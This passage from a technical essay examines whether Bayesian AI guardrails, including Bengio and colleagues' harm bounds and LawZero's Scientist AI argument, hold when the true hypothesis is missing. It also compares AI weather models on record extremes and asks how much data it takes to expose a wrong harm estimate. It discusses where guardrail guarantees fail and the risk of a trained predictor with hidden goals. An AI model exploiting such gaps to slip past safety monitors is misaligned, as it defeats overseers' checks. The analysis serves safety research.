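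The model did better when it could learn from similar storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that left out strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These versions predicted that Category 5 storms in that region would intensify, although they were generally less accurate than a version trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had not helped, probably because different physical processes drive them.

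*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes two AI models that forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The researchers who reported this result attribute the models' success to similar events in other parts of the world.

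*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. StormGen was trained without the 96 storm windows that had the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity. Given the initial rainfall of each missing storm and a setting for extreme storms, it generated many storms beyond the range of its training data. This shows that a model can generate unseen extremes, but not that it would give them the right probability, since the setting already called for an extreme storm.

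### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They looked at local records, which are values beyond any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. Counting each location and time separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

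The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few of these events, and the further the weather went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, so consulting several of them would give less protection than if their errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues think HRES does better because physical laws still apply beyond the range of past weather. If they are right, a fixed link between ordinary and extreme events makes HRES safer here because the link is roughly correct.

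However, these AI models give a single forecast, and training on squared error makes it an estimate of the average outcome. Even a perfect estimate of the average will look too low on days chosen for being extreme. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives tomorrow's temperature a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. When the temperature exceeds 40°C, it averages about 3°C above the forecast mean. When it exceeds 42°C, it averages about 4.7°C above. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that an error that grows with the size of the record doesn't prove that AI models can't extrapolate.

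Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also comparing one AI model with HRES on events that both had forecast to break a record. HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison at a coarser resolution, they found that the ranking for temperature could reverse depending on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth. The AI models more consistently had larger errors than HRES on the strength of observed wind records.

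Newer AI weather models produce ensembles, or sets of possible outcomes, so researchers can check how much probability they assign to a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every outcome in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for one AI ensemble and 11 to 21 percent for the other. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' average probability of a heat record was also within about 6 percent of the observed frequency, so they were not harm-blind about this kind of event.

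Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles did well overall on heat records. Their score accounts for both missed records and false alarms, and covers only the part of the forecast beyond a chosen threshold. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics-based ensemble with the threshold at the old record, and 55 to 62 percent better with it two local standard deviations higher.

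Much of this improvement came from days on which no such extreme occurred. On the 28 observations that passed the higher threshold, the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2 had forecast errors 17.9 percent larger than the physics-based ensemble's, even though its overall score was 60.9 percent better. Two of the four AI ensembles forecast these extremes at about two-thirds of their observed frequency, and the other two at more than twice the observed frequency. These frequency errors are far smaller than hypothesis A's ten-thousandfold error, but 28 observations, some probably from the same heatwave, are too few to measure the true frequency well.

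Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI ensemble predicted the locations of about 90 percent of 41 tropical cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble did. But the AI ensemble tended to underestimate peak winds, except in the longest-range forecasts.

Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that record-breaking weather may not be new to a model trained on the whole world, because similar weather may have occurred somewhere else. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing a harm that never appears in the data by removing strong storms across the entire tropics from the training data. But they tested only FourCastNet, which is older than the AI ensembles and gives a single forecast for each starting state.

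## What happens to published harm bounds when the true hypothesis is missing

A guardrail can check the learner's leading hypothesis along with others that fit the data less well, and block an action if any of them gives harm a high enough probability. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that guardrails of this kind can produce harm estimates at least as high as the true probability of harm. They assume in their proofs that the prior gives the true hypothesis a positive weight.

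### The bound for independent data

The simpler theorem covers independent observations and a countable hypothesis class, whose members could be listed one by one. For a given action, let h(τ) be the harm probability under hypothesis τ and w(τ) the posterior weight of τ. The guardrail selects the hypothesis τ̃ with the largest product w(τ) · h(τ) and uses h(τ̃) as its estimate. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 and gives a harm probability of 1 percent, while another has a weight of 0.1 and gives 20 percent. The products are 0.009 and 0.02, so the guardrail's estimate is 20 percent.

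The proof starts from a theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949. If nature drew the true hypothesis at random from the prior, the posterior would converge on it, except perhaps for a set of hypotheses with a total prior weight of zero. In a countable class, no hypothesis with a positive prior weight can belong to that set. After enough observations, the truth therefore has the highest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on,

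w(truth) · h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) · h(τ̃) ≥ w(truth) · h(truth).

The left inequality holds because no hypothesis has more weight than the truth, and the right one holds because τ̃ has the largest product of w and h. Dividing by w(truth) gives the bound, h(τ̃) ≥ h(truth). If the truth had no prior weight, it might be one of Doob's exceptions, and the last step would divide by zero. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

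### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations usually depend on what it did before, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require independence. It rests on the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight, which Bayes' theorem gives as

1 / w(truth) = Σ P(τ) · τ(D) / [P(truth) · truth(D)], summed over the hypotheses τ.

τ(D) is the probability that τ gives to all the data so far. The average of τ(D)/truth(D) over data drawn from the truth is at most 1, because multiplying the ratio by truth(D) gives τ(D), and these probabilities sum to at most 1. The same reasoning applies at each new observation, so the expected value of 1/w(truth) never rises. The paper compares 1/w(truth) to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding.

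Ville's inequality, from 1939, implies that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ. The starting value here is 1/P(truth), so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δ · P(truth). For example, if the truth has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99 percent chance that its weight never drops below 1 in 100,000.

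The guardrail uses the credible set described earlier. The set's cut-off is a fraction α of a combined weight that can't exceed 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is less than δ · P(truth), the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.

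The credible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which uses it in a system that imitates a human demonstrator. The imitator chooses each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a related agent that plans for the worst case over a set of world models. That agent's safety guarantee also depends on an assumption about the model class.

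Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Designers would have to estimate that weight, which can be tiny in a broad class of hypotheses. One common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. A true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, shorter than this paragraph, would then have a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a 99 percent guarantee would need an α of about 10⁻³⁰³. Early data can help by raising the true hypothesis's weight before the guarantee has to start, but only if its prior weight is above zero.

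### Putting the closest hypothesis in the place of the truth

If the truth has a prior weight of zero, δ · P(truth) is also zero, so no positive α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues remark that, for independent data, their convergence result can be adapted by replacing the true hypothesis with the hypotheses that have the smallest KL divergence from it. The adapted result is essentially Berk's theorem, and in infinite classes it needs extra conditions like those discussed earlier.

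Suppose a single closest hypothesis comes to dominate the posterior. The inequalities above still hold with "closest" in place of "truth", and they give h(τ̃) ≥ h(closest), but the true probability of harm no longer appears in the bound. In the example with hypotheses A and B, the closest hypothesis is A, which gives the catastrophe a probability of 1 in a billion. The bound therefore guarantees only that the estimate is at least 1 in a billion, when the true probability is 1 in 100,000.

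If several hypotheses tie for closest, the bound covers whichever currently has the highest posterior probability. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner believes it lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that an action's probability of harm is 1 in 100 under the 20 percent hypothesis and 1 in a million under the 80 percent hypothesis. The guardrail ignores the 1 in 100 figure whenever the odds for the 80 percent hypothesis exceed 10,000 to 1. The chance that they exceed this after 100 tosses is 24 percent.

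For dependent data, the substitution can fail outright. The proof needs the average of τ(D)/truth(D) to be at most 1, and with the closest hypothesis in the denominator it may be larger. In the drawer of coins, type B (60 percent heads) is closest to the 70 percent coin. The ratio of type C's probability to type B's is 0.9/0.6 for heads and 0.1/0.4 for tails, so its average is

0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.125.

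The expected odds of C against B thus grow by 12.5 percent per toss, even though the odds almost always fall toward zero in the long run. The average factor by which the odds are multiplied on each toss is guaranteed to stay at or below 1 only if no mixture of the closest hypothesis with another is closer to the truth than the closest hypothesis alone. Here, mixing some of type C into B gets closer to 70 percent. Ville's inequality therefore does not guarantee that even the closest hypothesis will always stay in the credible set.

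### How long a cautious hypothesis survives

A false hypothesis can still protect the user while it remains in the credible set. With equal prior weights, hypothesis B stays in the set until the odds against it reach about 1/α. Those odds grow at B's excess divergence, so it survives for roughly

ln(1/α) / (excess divergence) observations.

B's excess divergence is 0.00092 nats per observation. If α is one in a million, ln(1/α) is 13.8, so B drops out of the set after about 15,000 observations. The chance that no catastrophe has happened by then is 86 percent. When B drops out, the highest harm probability in the set falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

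The table applies this to a guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 1 in a million. The action's true risk is ten times that limit, so the guardrail should always block it.

| How the guardrail estimates harm | Observations before it allows the action | Chance of no catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 2,400 | 98% |
| Hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability | 10,000 | 90% |
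| Highest in the credible set, α = 10⁻³ | 7,500 | 93% |
| Highest in the credible set, α = 10⁻⁶ | 15,000 | 86% |
| Highest in the credible set, α = 10⁻¹² | 30,000 | 74% |
| Highest in the credible set, α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 250,000 | 8% |

Taking the worst case over a credible set helps. With α at one in a million, the guardrail blocks the action about six times as long as it would with a simple average. But the time B stays in the set grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so squaring α just doubles it. That time is also inversely proportional to the excess divergence. If each observation were a long document on which B did worse by one nat, B would drop out of the set after 14 documents. Slower updating would lengthen all these times.

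These figures use average rates. If the ordinary data are coin tosses, as in the earlier comparison, chance typically shifts the point at which B drops out by about 5,000 observations in either direction. In runs without a catastrophe, B drops out a little sooner, after about 13,700 observations, because each uneventful observation is slight evidence against it.

A catastrophe multiplies B's odds by 10,000. That can bring B back into the set, but only if the catastrophe comes within about the first 23,000 observations. The chance of that is 20 percent. If the first catastrophe comes later, the guardrail will typically allow the same action again right afterwards.

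The outcome is very different if the class includes the truth. Suppose A's ordinary forecasts are exactly right and the class also contains a hypothesis that combines them with B's harm probability. Even if that hypothesis starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, the theorem gives it about a 99.9 percent chance of staying in the set forever.

### A guarantee that runs out

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note about the 2024 theorems, argues that the bound has no approximately correct fallback when the truth is missing. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* is right that the theorem as stated then promises nothing. But part of the proof still works. Let τ′ be a hypothesis in the class that is close to the truth, and let L be the number of nats by which the truth leads τ′ in total log score so far. Then

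1 / w(τ′) = [Σ P(τ) · τ(D) / truth(D)] · exp(L) / P(τ′).

The expected value of the part in square brackets starts at 1 and never rises, whether or not the truth is in the class. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of τ′ is always at least δ · P(τ′) · exp(−L). So τ′ stays in the credible set at least until L reaches ln[δ · P(τ′)/α].

If the observations are independent, L grows on average by the KL divergence of τ′ per observation. Suppose again that A's ordinary forecasts are exact, so B's divergence is 0.001 nats. With δ at 1 percent and α at one in a million, L can reach ln 5,000, or 8.5, which takes about 8,500 observations on average. The guarantee weakens gradually as the nearest cautious hypothesis gets farther from the truth, but it would have to last much longer to be useful. For it to last a million observations, B's divergence would have to be below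 0.0000085 nats, which is like estimating a fair coin's probability of heads to within 0.2 percentage points.

### A weaker condition that would be enough

The last step of the credible-set proof requires only that some hypothesis in the set give the action at least its true probability of harm. The bound therefore holds if the set contains such a hypothesis in every context, even if that hypothesis is false and differs from one context to the next. For example, one hypothesis might overestimate the risk of fire and underestimate the risk of flood, while another does the reverse. Neither is safe to use alone, but taking the higher estimate works for both dangers.

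The rule that maximises weight times harm probability requires a stronger condition. If a cautious hypothesis has a hundredth of the leading hypothesis's weight, the rule is only guaranteed to return at least a hundredth of the cautious hypothesis's harm probability. That hypothesis would therefore have to overstate the danger a hundredfold to guarantee protection.

The condition is easy to meet at the start. A hypothesis that gives every action a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe meets it for almost any action, but the guardrail would then block nearly everything. When the true probability is 1 in 100,000, that hypothesis loses about 0.105 nats per observation and leaves the set after about 130 observations. If it assigned a high chance of catastrophe only to actions the agent never takes, it would lose nothing, which is how the excessive caution described earlier can persist.

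If the class is finite, the data are independent, and there is a single KL-closest hypothesis, every other hypothesis eventually drops out of the credible set. The condition then requires the closest hypothesis to be cautious in every context. If the closest hypothesis is harm-blind, using a credible set therefore only delays the problem.

Designers can check part of this. They can use log scores to track how fast each hypothesis is losing posterior weight and predict when a cautious one will drop out. They can also keep a list of the hypotheses that have dropped out and check what each one predicts for a proposed action. In the example, the list would show that B's risk estimate was 1 in 100,000, but not whether B was right.

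Settling that requires comparing the guardrail's estimate with the true probability of harm. This takes either enough recorded outcomes from similar actions, or independent knowledge of how the harm happens and what limits its probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls this kind of requirement circular, because checking that the class contains the truth amounts to checking the world model that the guarantee was supposed to make trustworthy. The objection is weaker against the condition above, which concerns only harm probabilities and allows the rest of the world model to be wrong. An engineer might know an upper limit on how often a valve fails without having a correct theory of the whole plant. But the guardrail could then use that limit directly, and such limits are hardest to find for novel actions.

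### What the experiments tested

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an "exploding bandit", a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten known features, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features pay. The reward is the number of paying features the action has, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. They designed the game to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

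The hidden list has 1,024 possible values, and the agent starts with equal confidence in each. It updates its posterior after every reward and tends to choose actions with high expected rewards, for up to 25 steps. A guardrail removes any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a limit. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of several limits and compared four guardrails:

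- One that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions when the limit was low. At a limit of 10 percent it had many, as one would expect, since 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each would cause an explosion 93 percent of the time.
- One that averaged over the posterior also had no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits. It generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the hidden list.
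- One that used the credible set depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. In between, it did about as well as the average.
- One that maximised weight times harm probability was about as cautious as the credible set with a low α, even though the game broke that theorem's assumption of independent data.

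In a separate test without guardrails, the highest estimate in the credible set exceeded the true risk at least as often as the theorem guarantees, and much more often for larger values of α. This overall rate was misleading because the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

These results show how α affects the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, but they don't test misspecification. The hidden list was always one of the agent's 1,024 hypotheses, and the agent knew the exact form of the noise. Suppose instead that the noise followed the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution from the earlier table. Once the agent had worked out the hidden list, its estimate for an action whose average reward was four standard deviations below the threshold would be 56 times too low. A smaller α would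 only delay this, because the same noise distribution is built into every hypothesis.

Cohen and colleagues ran a similar test of the imitation learner, simulating a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. The clients would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about 530,000 models of the travel agent, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 490 times per run and no client quit. Here too, one of the models was exactly right. The researchers call the need for a true model one of the main weaknesses of their results and say that meeting it is often infeasible. They think it plausible that if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either. This doesn't help if the best available model is wrong about that event.

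*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tests a safety bound under misspecification, though not a Bayesian one. The bound is a minimum for the probability that every part of a system succeeds, and it comes from a fitted model of how the parts fail together. The model matched the true success rates for each part and each pair of parts, but it put the probability that all of them succeed at 0.392, when the true value was 0.330. In 200 repetitions with 250 trials each, the bound was at or below the true probability 36 percent of the time. With 2,000 trials each, this fell to 1 percent, because the extra data moved the bound closer to the model's 0.392. A valid bound would be at or below the true probability about 95 percent of the time at either size. The researchers chose the worst true distribution with those success rates, so typical errors may be smaller.

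### LawZero's 2026 safety argument

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues asks a different question. Its subject is the Scientist AI's predictor, a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and the danger that training produces a network with hidden goals. The main theorem says that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training loss, and defines R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The researchers expect R to be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

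One of their examples is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If only 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers use this figure to illustrate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

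The argument doesn't apply to errors in the posterior. A single false hypothesis about how gradual influence affects people could lower the harm estimate for all 10,000 messages at once, much as one maintenance fault can disable two circuit breakers. A predictor that matched the posterior, including these errors, would have zero training loss.

Such a predictor wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem either. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system never answered, and both log-odds are calculated from the posterior. Suppose releasing an answer would really raise the probability of a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, an increase of 6.9 in log-odds. If the posterior has settled on a hypothesis under which the answer doesn't affect that probability, the calculated increase is zero.

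Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest in the sense that it reports the posterior without any ulterior aim, but they acknowledge that the posterior can still be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. They leave open whether the predictor recognises the relevant hazards, and treat this as a question of whether a finite dataset contains enough information. If the true hypothesis is missing, however, even unlimited data may not be enough. They exclude that case by assuming realizability and a prior that gives every model in the class a positive weight.

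The paper also assumes that the guarded system would be safe if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this, because many small increases in risk could add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. But this assumption also concerns harm as the posterior estimates it, so a harm-blind posterior could satisfy it.

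There are good reasons for this scope. The posterior has no goals, so it is a natural standard for detecting a predictor that does. Training can also aim at the posterior, since more computing power can bring the network closer to it without new data. This lets the researchers treat safety as an optimisation problem. A predictor that hides its goals would be dangerous even with a perfect hypothesis class, so an argument against that possibility is valuable in itself. But when LawZero announced the paper, it called the Scientist AI an ideal solution for monitoring and guardrailing frontier AI systems, and that use depends on the question the theorems leave open.

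### Human theories and partial theories

In his blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the assumption behind the 2024 theorems as a sufficiently broad prior. His earlier post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, explains why he expects a broad class of hypotheses to be good enough. He proposes using computer programs of any length as hypotheses, and argues that these would include a correct explanation of the data, or at least the best one that a human could assemble from existing theories. But the theorems need the correct explanation, and the best human one may not be correct.

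Bengio considers overlooked hypotheses the most serious danger, because they could make an AI confidently wrong about harm, whereas spurious ones would mostly make it too cautious. He is mainly concerned with hypotheses that the exact posterior favours but the neural network misses. He proposes having the AI read all human theories and discard those that conflict with the data. The AI would then take into account any plausible human theory that predicted harm from an action.

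This comes close to the weaker condition above, and it would help with dangers that people already understand. But most human theories are approximations, like hypothesis B, which was right about the catastrophe and slightly wrong about ordinary events. Bayes' rule eliminates such a theory more slowly than it eliminates a conspiracy theory, but just as surely.

A complete theory of the world is too large to compute with, so one open problem in the 2024 paper is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautionary stories people tell themselves before a risky decision. Bengio and colleagues add that this might remove the need for a prior that gives weight to one correct model of everything.

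In the two-hypothesis example, a partial theory might cover only the catastrophe. A's version would put its probability at 1 in a billion and B's at 1 in 100,000, and ordinary data would not change the weight of either. After 15,000 observations without a catastrophe, B's version would still have a weight of 46 percent, so the guardrail would keep blocking the action. But ordinary data sometimes contain evidence about a harm, as the failures of individual parts did for reactor shutdown systems, so someone would have to decide which observations each partial theory must explain. Nobody has yet proved a harm bound for theories of this kind.

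## How much data it takes to expose a wrong harm estimate

A record of past outcomes can limit the probability of a harm without any world model. Suppose an action has a fixed probability p of causing harm, and n independent trials have caused none. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

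When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials with no harm.

In the two-hypothesis example, B dropped out of the credible set after about 15,000 observations, and the guardrail then relied on A's estimate of 1 in a billion. On its own, a record of that length without harm supports an estimate no lower than 2 in 10,000. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from the hypothesis class. Supporting A's estimate from the record alone would take about 3 billion trials without harm.

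Showing that an estimate is much too low takes fewer observations, because an occurrence of the harm is strong evidence against such an estimate. The table shows how long the record must be for an 80 percent chance of exposing the error, assuming a true probability of 1 in 100,000 and a test that wrongly rejects a correct estimate at most 5 percent of the time.

| How far the estimate is too low | Expected number of catastrophes in the record | Observations needed |
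|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18 | 1.8 million |
| 10-fold | 3 | 300,000 |
| 100-fold or more | 1.6 | 160,000 |

A single catastrophe is enough to discredit hypothesis A, but an observer has to wait for it to happen and survive it. Only trials of the action in question count, so if only 1 observation in 1,000 involves that action, each figure in the last column must be multiplied by 1,000.

### The same problem in life-critical software

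Engineers who certify aircraft and reactor software have faced this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour mission must be at most 1 in a billion. At that limit, the system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

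Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a Bayesian should conclude from t₀ hours of testing without a failure. In their model, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ,

where a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who starts out ignorant (a = 1, b = 0), there is an even chance that the system will run for another t₀ hours. If a is 1 and b is positive, the median time to failure is b hours before the test and b + t₀ hours after it. A thousand clean hours can thus raise the median from 999,000 hours to a million, but almost all of that million was there at the start. As Littlewood and Strigini put it, anyone who needs a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million already.

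They also considered whether a good development method could justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all n projects so far, an observer who began ignorant of its success rate should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

Requirements have since become stricter. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in a billion, compared with 1 in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. The lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on how much evidence a particular system allows and how much confidence someone wants in the claim. Littlewood and Strigini correct readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000.

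### Why good average scores don't settle the matter

A forecast can have an excellent average score and still be wrong about the extremes, so comparing average scores may not reduce the data needed to expose a wrong harm estimate, even though every observation gets a score, including the uneventful ones. The harm term is an example of this for the log score, and Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a version for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores.

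Their theorem concerns how quickly probabilities fall off toward the extremes. Two distributions are tail equivalent if they have the same upper limit (which may be infinite) and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding x approaches a positive, finite number as x approaches that limit. For a given scoring rule and true distribution, if the set of possible forecasts is convex and includes one with a heavier tail than the truth, it also includes forecasts that are not tail equivalent to the truth but whose expected scores are arbitrarily close to the best possible.

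The proof mixes a small share λ of the heavy-tailed distribution into the true distribution. Far enough out, the heavy tail dominates however small λ is, but the expected score barely changes. With the log score, for example, the mixture gives every outcome at least 1 − λ times its true probability density, so its score is at most −ln(1 − λ) nats worse than the true distribution's, which is about λ.

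The forecasts in this proof overstate the extremes, which is the safer error for a guardrail. But the argument also works in reverse, when the truth is the mixture and the forecast is the distribution without the heavy tail. The forecast's expected loss is then at most λ times what it would be if the heavy-tailed distribution were the whole truth. Suppose the truth is 99.9 percent normal and 0.1 percent the Student-t distribution from the earlier table, and the forecast is purely normal. The forecast loses at most 0.000047 nats per observation on average, but it understates the probability of a six-standard-deviation event by a factor of about 290.

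The misleading forecast in the theorem is built to suit a scoring rule chosen beforehand, so another rule might expose it. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) examined whether a collection of rules could solve this problem. They proved that if some rule in the collection always penalises a heavier-tailed forecast by at least a fixed amount, then the penalties across the collection have no upper limit whenever the truth has a heavier tail than the forecast. Such a collection could be used to check whether a forecast has the right kind of tail, but not to usefully rank forecasts that all have the wrong kind, and scoring rules exist mainly to rank imperfect forecasts.

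Despite the theorem, scores can still carry information about rare events. A strictly proper rule gives the truth a better expected score than any given wrong forecast, and enough data will reveal the difference. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that less extreme quantities, such as a high quantile, are easier to assess. Scores can also assess the probability that damage exceeds a stated level, though the harm term limits how quickly. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which applies scoring rules to neural networks that make predictions from tables of data, also warns that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

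### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the days when disaster struck stops ordinary days from outweighing the rare ones, but it also makes predicting disaster every day the best strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this happens because only the probability given to disaster affects the score on those days.

In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, one forecaster knew the true distribution of each outcome, and an "extremist" always shifted that distribution upward by 2.5. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had an average log score of −1.22 and the extremist had −5.90, where higher is better. On the highest 5 percent of outcomes, their scores were −2.30 and −1.88, so the extremist looked better.

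The public often judges forecasters this way. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A fair test of their forecasts would also have counted the times they gave similar assurances and no earthquake followed.

Lerch and colleagues explain that an evaluator can safely select cases by forecast but not by outcome. An auditor could therefore collect all the actions to which a guardrail gave a harm probability below 1 in 1,000 and count the harms among them. Another remedy is a weighted score that remains proper, such as the censored likelihood score, which treats all outcomes below a threshold as one outcome, "not extreme", and scores the rest in detail. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, this score again ranked the informed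 forecaster far above the extremist.

Such scores often had less power to identify the better forecast than the ordinary log score. Lerch and colleagues trace this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test has more power than one that compares their full likelihoods. Here neither A nor B is exactly right, so the lemma doesn't justify relying on the full likelihood, which favours A. A score that counts only the catastrophe would measure the right thing, but it would give no result until a catastrophe happened.

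### A quiet record favours the bolder forecast

Until the catastrophe happens, the wrong hypothesis, A, will outscore B even if the score counts only how well each predicts the catastrophe. A gains 0.00001 nats on B with each uneventful observation. This margin never varies, so A's lead would be overwhelmingly significant in a test that compares the lead with its variability.

*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) studies this effect in the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasters. The test divides the average difference in score by an estimate of its standard error. Suppose each forecaster gives an interval that should contain the outcome 99 percent of the time. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty for any miss, and lower is better. When the outcome falls inside both intervals, the difference in score is just the difference in width, which was known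 in advance. Only the misses, or exceedances, carry new information, so their number is the effective sample size. For intervals that miss 1 percent of the time, 10,000 observations give an effective sample size of little more than 100.

A comparison needs at least as many exceedances when the event is rarer, so it needs more observations. In one simulation, Coelho compared a correct interval with one that was too narrow, using a method that allows a check after every observation. Exposing the narrow interval typically took about 200 misses, whether the intended miss rate was 20 percent or 0.5 percent.

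When few outcomes fall outside the forecast intervals, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the narrower interval, because it scores better by a steady margin on every day without a miss. Coelho simulated two forecasters with equal expected scores, 250 observations and a 1 percent miss rate. The test significantly favoured the narrower intervals in 12 percent of samples, instead of the intended 2.5 percent.

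Coelho then compared six models of financial risk on daily returns from seven stock indices between 2000 and 2026. Each model forecast the loss that should be exceeded on only 2.5 percent of days, and the average loss on those days. The less conservative of two models is the one that forecasts the smaller average loss. Coelho applied the test to windows of 250 days, the length of the regulatory backtesting sample, and checked each significant result against the models' ranking on all the other days.

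| Forecast level | Contradicted by the other days, when the test favoured the less conservative model | Contradicted by the other days, when the test favoured the more conservative model |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5 percent | 18.4% | 6.9% |
| 99 percent | 21.1% | 10.5% |

These percentages are uncertain because the windows for different indices overlap in time and so share market conditions. Coelho's 95 percent interval for the gap at the 97.5 percent level runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, and the interval at the 99 percent level starts at zero. Most of the gap at the 97.5 percent level disappeared when Coelho found the test's cut-offs by resampling the data instead of assuming a normal distribution, but resampling can't add information that the window lacks.

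Coelho also proves that, without an assumption about how large losses can get, data can show that the less conservative forecast of average loss is worse, but no valid test can reliably show that it is better. This is because a very small chance of an enormous loss could reverse the ranking, and such a loss would almost certainly not appear in the sample. A guardrail's designers face a similar difficulty if they want to replace a conservative harm estimator with a less conservative one after a year with little harm.

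### Checks that don't have to wait for the catastrophe

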